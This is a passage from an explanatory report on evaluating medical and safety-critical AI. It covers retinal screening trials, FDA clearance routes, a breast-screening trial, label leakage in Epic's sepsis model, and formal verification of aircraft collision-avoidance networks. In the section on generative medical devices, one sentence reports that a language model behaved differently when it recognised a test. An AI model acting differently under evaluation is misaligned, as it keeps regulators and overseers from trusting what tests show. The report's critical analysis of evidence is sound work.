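The main figures exclude 73 of the 892 people who completed every step. The Wisconsin centre had no complete grading for 40 of them. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, above the 75% minimum.

The software rejected the other 33 patients' photographs as too poor to use, and ten of these patients had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the sensitivity to 83%, while counting them as referred would raise it to 88%. The second count is fairer if clinics follow the FDA's instructions to retest these patients at once or refer them.

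Cataracts and other clouding of the lens were much more common among the 73 participants outside the main analysis than among those in it. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race between the two groups, although Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of those in the main analysis.

### The FDA's conditions

The FDA restricted IDx-DR to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. The agency's decision summary, which appears in full in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, also lists conditions for any later device of this type. Developers must:

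- test the device under the expected conditions of use and report its accuracy with confidence intervals
- measure how much results vary between operators and cameras
- train users and test whether the training works
- specify in advance which changes to the software could affect safety
- warn users not to screen for other diseases

Developers must also document the algorithms in full, but they need not give a reason for any individual result.

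The warning about other diseases matters because the trial covered only retinopathy. Eleven participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them.

The trial did not follow participants to see whether they kept their sight, so the FDA inferred a benefit from what doctors already knew about the disease. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a missed case, and a false alarm leads only to an eye examination that the patient should have every year anyway. Abràmoff and colleagues say there is widespread evidence that early detection helps patients with retinopathy, but no such evidence for glaucoma. The case for an equally accurate glaucoma screener would therefore be weaker. IDx-DR fits London's argument that proven performance can justify using a system nobody can fully explain, but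 its justification also relied on a causal explanation of the disease.

### How often a positive result is correct

As with the invented stroke system, the chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of screened people who have it, then:

chance that a positive is correct = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

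Of the 500 trial participants the researchers had not recruited for high blood sugar, 97 (about 20%) had the disease. A clinic whose patients control their diabetes well might have a rate of 5%. The table applies the trial's estimates to 1,000 people at each rate.

| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Correct positives | 174 | 44 |
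| False positives | 74 | 88 |
| Chance that a positive is correct | 70% | 33% |

At the lower rate of disease, two of every three referrals are false alarms, even though the software is just as accurate. Negative results are more reliable, and the software misses about 6 cases per 1,000 people screened instead of 26.

A test of a different retinal camera in Liberia shows how strong this effect can be. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports a specificity of 99.7%, far higher than that of IDx-DR, yet only 71% of the positive results were correct. Together with the sensitivity of 91%, these figures imply that about one person in 100 had the disease.

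### IDx-DR in use

Later studies suggest that the software rarely misses disease that specialists can see in the same photographs, but that poor photographs are a bigger problem than they were in the trial. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, IDx-DR could not grade 209 of 1,350 patients (15%), compared with 4% in the trial. Two specialists agreed with all 795 of its negative results, but they read the same images as the software, so they would have missed any disease outside the frame.

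Measured accuracy also depends on how experts define the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which the software's sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another.

Screening helps only if patients then see a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes a US study in which 99 of 279 patients screened with IDx-DR had a follow-up within three months, compared with 14 of 117 screened without it. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

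According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts legal liability for the system's results by contract and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis of 2019 to 2023 in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI-based screening.

### Clearance by similarity

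IDx-DR reached the US market through the De Novo route because IDx had no earlier device to compare it with. This route requires a company to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on such a comparison. Most companies instead use 510(k), in which they show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 877 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 had come through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo.

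This is normal for medical devices. *Two decades of growth and trends in the FDA authorization* covers 47,712 devices of all kinds that used one of these two routes between 2005 and 2024, and 0.4% of them were De Novo.

The evidence a new device needs depends on the earlier device it is compared with. Later retinal software could be compared with IDx-DR, and the FDA's conditions require clinical performance data for those products too. When IDx sought clearance for version 2.3 of its software, it reported a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, compared with 87.4% and 89.5% for version 2.0. But if the first device in a chain had little clinical evidence, its successors may also have little. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

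### Counting the evidence

Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched the FDA's public summaries for links to registered clinical trials and searched a database of medical papers for published results.

| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
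| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The registry lists four of the 34 trials as retrospective, meaning they used existing data, so at most 30 were prospective. In 28 of the trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure. IDx-DR's trial is of this type.

An earlier review of the FDA's summaries for 691 AI devices cleared through 2023 also found patient outcomes for only three. Nearly half of the summaries omitted the study's design, and about 95% lacked some or all demographic information. But the review found prospective studies for 53 devices, more than Abulibdeh and colleagues found among twice as many devices, probably because a study can be prospective without appearing in a trial registry or being linked in an FDA summary.

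These counts are strong evidence that doctors and patients usually can't check from public sources whether a device improves health, but weak evidence about whether the devices work. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that companies may hold unpublished studies, that some FDA summaries were unavailable, and that they had no comparison group of devices without AI. They also did not sort the devices by risk or by how closely a doctor supervises them. This matters because a program that decides who sees a specialist needs stronger evidence than one that sharpens an image for a radiologist.

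A registered trial also does not mean that a device succeeded. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had been recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. This gives some idea of how often problems are found, but a recall can have causes unrelated to the device's accuracy.

### Randomising the use of software

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, provides stronger evidence because it compared outcomes for women screened with and without the help of software. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped them spot suspicious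 areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026.

| | With software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
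| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with the software was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the software if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and 1.18 is just below that limit. The trial did not establish that the software reduces interval cancers, because a difference this size could easily be due to chance, although a headline in the medical newspaper AusDoc stated that it cuts them by 12%. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.031). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

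MASAI tested the software together with the radiologists and the rule for dividing the work, so it would have counted cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted a low score. A test on stored images could not do this. Deaths were not the trial's main outcome, and its results apply to one country's screening programme. Trials like this are also expensive. Fewer than two women in 1,000 had an interval cancer, so even with more than 100,000 participants the result only just met the researchers' standard. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that the tested version of a program may be obsolete by the time a trial ends.

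### When the inputs are open-ended

IDx-DR receives four photographs and gives one of two results. A medical chatbot can receive any text, answer the same question differently each time, and change when the supplier of its language model updates that model. In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate such products. The paper does not change FDA policy, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

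Developers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the FDA's view that, for generative devices, the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A random sample of 1,000 real conversations would still measure a chatbot's average error rate about as precisely as a sample of 1,000 patients measures IDx-DR's. The other difficulties are that developers have no real conversations to sample before release, that an average can hide a dangerous response to an unusual patient, and that experts may disagree about whether a long answer is correct.

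The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how medical students qualify as doctors without being tested on every case they might meet. A developer would first put the finished product through a set of standard tests. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas for these tests, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to rephrased questions.

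The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might run the product on past patients' data, or alongside real care with its answers hidden from the doctors. It could also use conversations with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or run a prospective study, though the FDA does not think every product would need one. The standard might be the performance of a median clinician or the consensus of a panel, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

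Riskier products would need more evidence. The FDA would judge risk by how independently a product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on treating poison ivy would be low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would be high risk. Products for patients might be rated riskier than products for doctors because patients are less able to judge an answer. The US exemption for recommendations a clinician can check reflects the same idea.

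The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a medical exam is informative partly through what examiners already know about people, such as that someone who can manage a difficult case can usually manage an easier one. A language model may fail an easy case after passing a hard one. It may also have seen the test questions during training, a problem the FDA acknowledges, or behave differently because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Running the product alongside real care would help with the last two problems.

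Some developers avoid part of the difficulty by restricting what the model does. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational program built around a fixed protocol.

### Moving evidence to after release

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat the standard tests periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not decided how manufacturers, hospitals and others would divide this work.

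Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one frozen version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument is strongest for products that change often. Innolitics also expects the exchange to save its clients money.

But monitoring, like the audits London proposes, catches errors only after they reach patients, and only if someone learns the right answer. A specialist discovers a false alarm from IDx-DR when examining the patient. A missed case may go unnoticed for a year or more, because a patient with a negative result has no reason to see a specialist. In the trial, 25 of the 581 negative results were wrong, so a clinic that sent 100 patients with negative results for a full examination would expect to find about four missed cases.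 Checking a chatbot that told people to stay at home would be harder, because someone would have to find out what happened to them.

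## The Epic sepsis model: good reported accuracy that did not hold in hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and it contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Treatment works best early, so hospitals want software that warns of sepsis before staff notice it. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis warning model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

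The model was a logistic regression, the same readable type that the pneumonia team chose over a neural network, but Epic kept it proprietary. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it calculated a score from 0 to 100 based on a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, test results, medications and procedures. Epic had fitted it to 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems. The company's documents listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

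### The test at Michigan

The first independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), checked the model's scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ damage within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

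The AUC was 0.63. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and only 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709, about two-thirds of all sepsis cases.

Most of the 843 patients didn't need the alert, because doctors gave 660 of them antibiotics no later than three hours after sepsis began, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* explains. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one patient for every 38 flagged.

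Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a senior member of the Michigan team, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. A billing code usually means that someone diagnosed sepsis, so the count can miss cases that staff never recognised.

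Distribution shift probably explains some of the rest. Researchers later compared the model's performance across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other existing illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Scores that rise after doctors act

In a second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined when the model's correct predictions arrived. The study used 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that the staff already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

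| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so when a doctor suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics, the order itself could raise the score. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about what the model is supposed to predict.

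A hypothetical example shows how good such a model can look. Of 1,000 hospital patients, 50 develop sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 40 of them and order antibiotics, and they also order antibiotics for 60 patients who turn out not to have it. Suppose the software flags every patient with an antibiotic order.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 |

Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity is 94%, and its AUC is 0.87 if tied pairs count as half. Before the doctors place their orders, it flags nobody and its AUC is 0.5. The patients who needed an alert were the ten whom the doctors missed, and it never flags them.

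Epic's model was less crude than this, and its reliance on doctors' orders accounts for only part of its drop in AUC. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before the first order, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the drop in Epic's model might have happened anyway, because less information is available early in a stay.

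The scoring method may also have lowered both models' results. It used the highest score from each stay, and patients without sepsis often stayed for days, which gave them more chances of a stray high score. The 0.47 is therefore an unreliable estimate of how well the model ranks patients at any one moment. The 0.87 still does not show how useful the model is, because it includes scores from after patients already had sepsis.

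### What would have caught the problem

Someone who read the list of inputs could have spotted the risk, since it included antibiotics and ward staff know when doctors order them. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said in 2021 its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. But a list of inputs doesn't show how much of the model's accuracy depends on any one of them.

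A complete causal account of the system would not have been enough either. The model's weights would show how much an antibiotic order changes the score but, as with the asthma pattern, understanding why that matters requires knowledge of hospitals.

Local testing is the usual advice, and it did expose the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. But a hospital that tested the model on whole stays could have got 0.87, higher than Epic's figures, and switched the alerts on with confidence. To avoid this, the test had to count only scores from before the first order. A hospital can set that cutoff without seeing inside the model, but it has to suspect that orders matter, so the test works best when the hospital also examines the model's inputs.

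Choosing a better outcome is hard. Researchers now mostly use Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both organ damage and a suspected infection. Studies that apply it to hospital records infer suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so they leave out patients whom nobody treated.

The definition can also place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before that onset would have come four hours after the average time at which they would have started treatment.

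### Epic's replies

Epic objected in 2021 that the Michigan researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one, with fewer false alarms. The company added that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The threshold objection is weak, because Michigan's alerts used that same threshold, a score of 6. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

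In 2024 an Epic spokesperson pointed instead to what happened to patients, citing studies in which the model cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% and brought antibiotics forward by about 40 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The 44% comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that this study identified sepsis cases from billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would fall even if the alert saved no lives.

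A randomised project in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, is better evidence for Epic. Patients whose care team saw the original model's alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses, so the benefit may have come partly from faster teamwork. An alert could also prompt doctors to act when they already suspect sepsis. Other hospitals can't count on the same benefit, though, and Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

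### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the original. Company documents obtained by STAT, a health news site, showed that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and had made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

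The new version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Epic changed the model type, inputs, outcome and training data together, so we can't tell from this study which change helped most.

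The result has its own weakness because the alerts were live, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Sepsis rates stayed level after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The new version is also unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and the analysis at Michigan excluded 30% of sepsis cases for this reason. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

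### TREWS and its evidence of benefit

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, has more evidence on patient outcomes. Its developers followed more than 590,000 encounters at five hospitals, including 6,877 with sepsis patients the system had flagged in time to study. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

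Clinicians also used TREWS, evaluating 89% of its alerts and confirming 38%, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*. At one health system with Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, though it accepts that the two systems differ in many other ways.

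But the mortality study compared prompt responses with slow or absent ones without assigning them at random. Doctors may respond fastest when a case is easy to recognise or the ward is quiet, and patients may do better then for other reasons. The study also didn't compare hospitals with and without TREWS. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) nevertheless reported that the tool had "reduced deaths by nearly 20%". A stronger test would randomise whether staff see the alerts, as MetroHealth did for Epic's original model.

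Good results at five hospitals may not carry over to others. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, tried to apply an earlier Hopkins score to intensive care patients in Utrecht and had trouble matching the patients, inputs and outcome. The FDA cleared a commercial version of TREWS through 510(k) in April 2026. The clearance text, on Innolitics' website, lists groups for whom the developer has not validated it, including children, maternity patients and people within 90 minutes of surgery.

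### What an accuracy figure has to state

The measured accuracy of the second version of Epic's model depended heavily on which patients were included. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, so that no alert could influence a doctor. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters, but about two-thirds of these were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart.

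The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis. It was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules and 0.85 under the CDC's, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. Thresholds don't transfer reliably between hospitals either. In the four-system study, Michigan detected 60% of cases with a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta reached the same sensitivity with a threshold of 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

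The timing of predictions affects measured accuracy even when every score comes from before the onset of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model's second version at three hospitals around Boston without training it on local data. When they judged each stay by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

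Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alarm can block a later, useful alert. The locally trained version at Mass General Brigham had a much higher AUC, 0.84, over the same eight-hour horizon, so anyone citing the model's accuracy should also state whether the hospital trained it on its own patients.

Dutta and colleagues reported enough detail to support a usable claim. Among adults at nine hospitals in 2024, the locally trained second version scored 82% of those who later met Sepsis-3 at 9 or more. The median warning time was 3.4 hours, and 11% of the patients it flagged went on to meet the definition. A hospital deciding whether to switch on the alerts would still need to know how many of those patients its doctors were already worried about.

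## Aircraft collision avoidance: partial proofs and the statistics of rare failures

Collision avoidance software warns pilots, or steers an unmanned aircraft, when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Researchers have compressed one such system into neural networks small enough for a computer to prove facts about them. But even a good proof covers only part of what can go wrong in the air, and mid-air collisions, unlike missed cases of sepsis in hospitals, are too rare to count in a trial.

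### Tables and the networks that compress them

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend according to rules that people wrote. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the US Federal Aviation Administration created a newer system, ACAS X, to reduce both collisions and unnecessary alerts. The paper compares the two systems on simulated encounters, where ACAS X does better on both measures.

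ACAS X gives advice computed by an optimisation program rather than written by hand. Engineers specify how aircraft tend to move, how uncertain the sensor readings are, and how bad a collision is compared with a needless alert. The program then calculates a score for each piece of advice in each situation and stores the scores in a large table. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the best score.

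ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

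The networks remain a research version. Most airliners still use TCAS, and the industry standards for ACAS X on airliners (2018) and unmanned aircraft (2020) use tables.

### A property in words and symbols

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units in six layers and receives five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (*ρ*), its direction (*θ*), its heading relative to the network's own aircraft (*ψ*), and the two speeds. The network scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

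One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it. In feet, radians and feet per second, the property is:

If 1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*(own) ≥ 980 and *v*(other) ≥ 960, then *s*(clear) > min(*s*(weak left), *s*(weak right), *s*(strong left), *s*(strong right)).

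Here *s* is the score for a piece of advice.

### How the solver splits cases

The solver searches for an input in the range that violates the property. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. If the network only multiplied and added, the simplex method, a standard technique, could do this search quickly. But each unit also computes max(0, *z*), which is 0 when *z* is negative and *z* otherwise. The solver can look for a violation in the first case, then in the second.

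A toy network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, two units *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), and the output *h*₁ + *h*₂. A solver must check whether the output can exceed 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding the units separately only shows that the output is at most 2. The solver can get a tighter bound by splitting *h*₁ into two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, *h*₁ equals *x* and *h*₂ is 0. If *x* is negative, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ equals −*x*. The output is at most 1 in both cases. One split is enough because each case for *h*₁ also determines the case for *h*₂.

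A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most of them by temporarily allowing violations of the max(0, *z*) rule and then repairing the violations. It splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to fix all the others. Unlike the accuracy proofs for small transformers, this method needs no explanation of how the network works.

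| Property | Networks where proved | Networks where refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft ahead and flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
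| Four properties, each checked on one network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Checking the head-on property for 42 networks took about eight hours in total. The refutation in the last row reflected a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

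### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days. In the 2026 verification competition, the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The leading programs now use graphics chips to calculate limits on many units at once, and they split cases only where the limits are too loose, as in the toy network.

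Network size is a poor measure of this progress. An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, but its properties cover whole classes of encounters, while the properties for the much larger VGGNet-16 concern changes to single images. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of small photographs correctly.

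Image classifiers can be hard to verify even when developers have trained them to make verification easier. On six such networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 checks within the limit of 1,000 seconds per check.

Researchers now also check properties other than robustness to small input changes. The 2026 tasks include checking whether a controller for a simulated drone is stable and whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input rises. A new file format also lets researchers specify properties that compare two networks.

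The verifiers themselves can be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in 2026 gave at least one incorrect answer or a counterexample that failed the organisers' check. The winner had one such error, and another program had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

Rounding can also make verification results unreliable. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens its guarantee. A long-term goal of the competition is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

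### What a proof leaves open

A proved property may not be the one that matters for avoiding a collision. In the head-on case above, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even if one aircraft instantly began the strongest turn, 3 degrees per second, it would move only about 20 feet sideways before then. The proof rules out an absurd answer, but avoiding the collision depends on what the network advised much earlier.

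A network that violates a property may still be safe. The 35 networks that sometimes gave "clear of conflict" the worst score strongly tended to repeat their previous advice. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable, even for distant aircraft. Deciding which properties a safe system needs still takes knowledge of flying.

The proof also takes the inputs as given. If a faulty sensor reports an approaching aircraft as distant, the network can satisfy every property and still give the wrong advice. Developers can widen the range of inputs to allow for small measurement errors, but not for an aircraft that the sensors miss.

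Finally, the property covers only the advice, but whether the aircraft collide depends on how both of them fly. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had received a TCAS instruction to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. To prove that advice prevents collisions, researchers need a model of how the aircraft move and how their pilots respond. Katz and colleagues point to earlier work that did part of this for a table-based ACAS X controller, and suggest combining it with theirs.

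### Simulated encounters and the risk ratio

Engineers justify the whole system mainly by simulation. They draw random encounters from statistical models of aircraft behaviour and simulate them for TCAS and ACAS X, as *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes. They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

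The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) uses a ratio of 0.005 for a version of ACAS X that advises changes in height and speed. In a million simulated encounters, that version would reduce near mid-air collisions from 3,010 to 15. The ratio includes any near collisions that the advice causes. Engineers measure unnecessary alerts separately, because pilots may stop trusting a system that often gives them.

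Simulation works well here because every run starts with two aircraft already close together, which makes rare near collisions common enough to count, much as importance sampling does for rare outputs of a network. Katz and colleagues mention earlier testing on 1.5 million simulated encounters. At 15 near collisions per million, these encounters would produce about 23, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 40%.

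However, the result depends on how well the encounter model matches real encounters. If real drones manoeuvre in ways that the model rarely generates, more runs will make the result more precise without correcting this mismatch. Adaptive stress testing partly addresses this by using reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail, but it still searches within a simulator.

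### The rule of three

Suppose a system has run for *n* hours without failing. How high could its failure rate still be? If each hour carries the same independent chance of failure *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* hours is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

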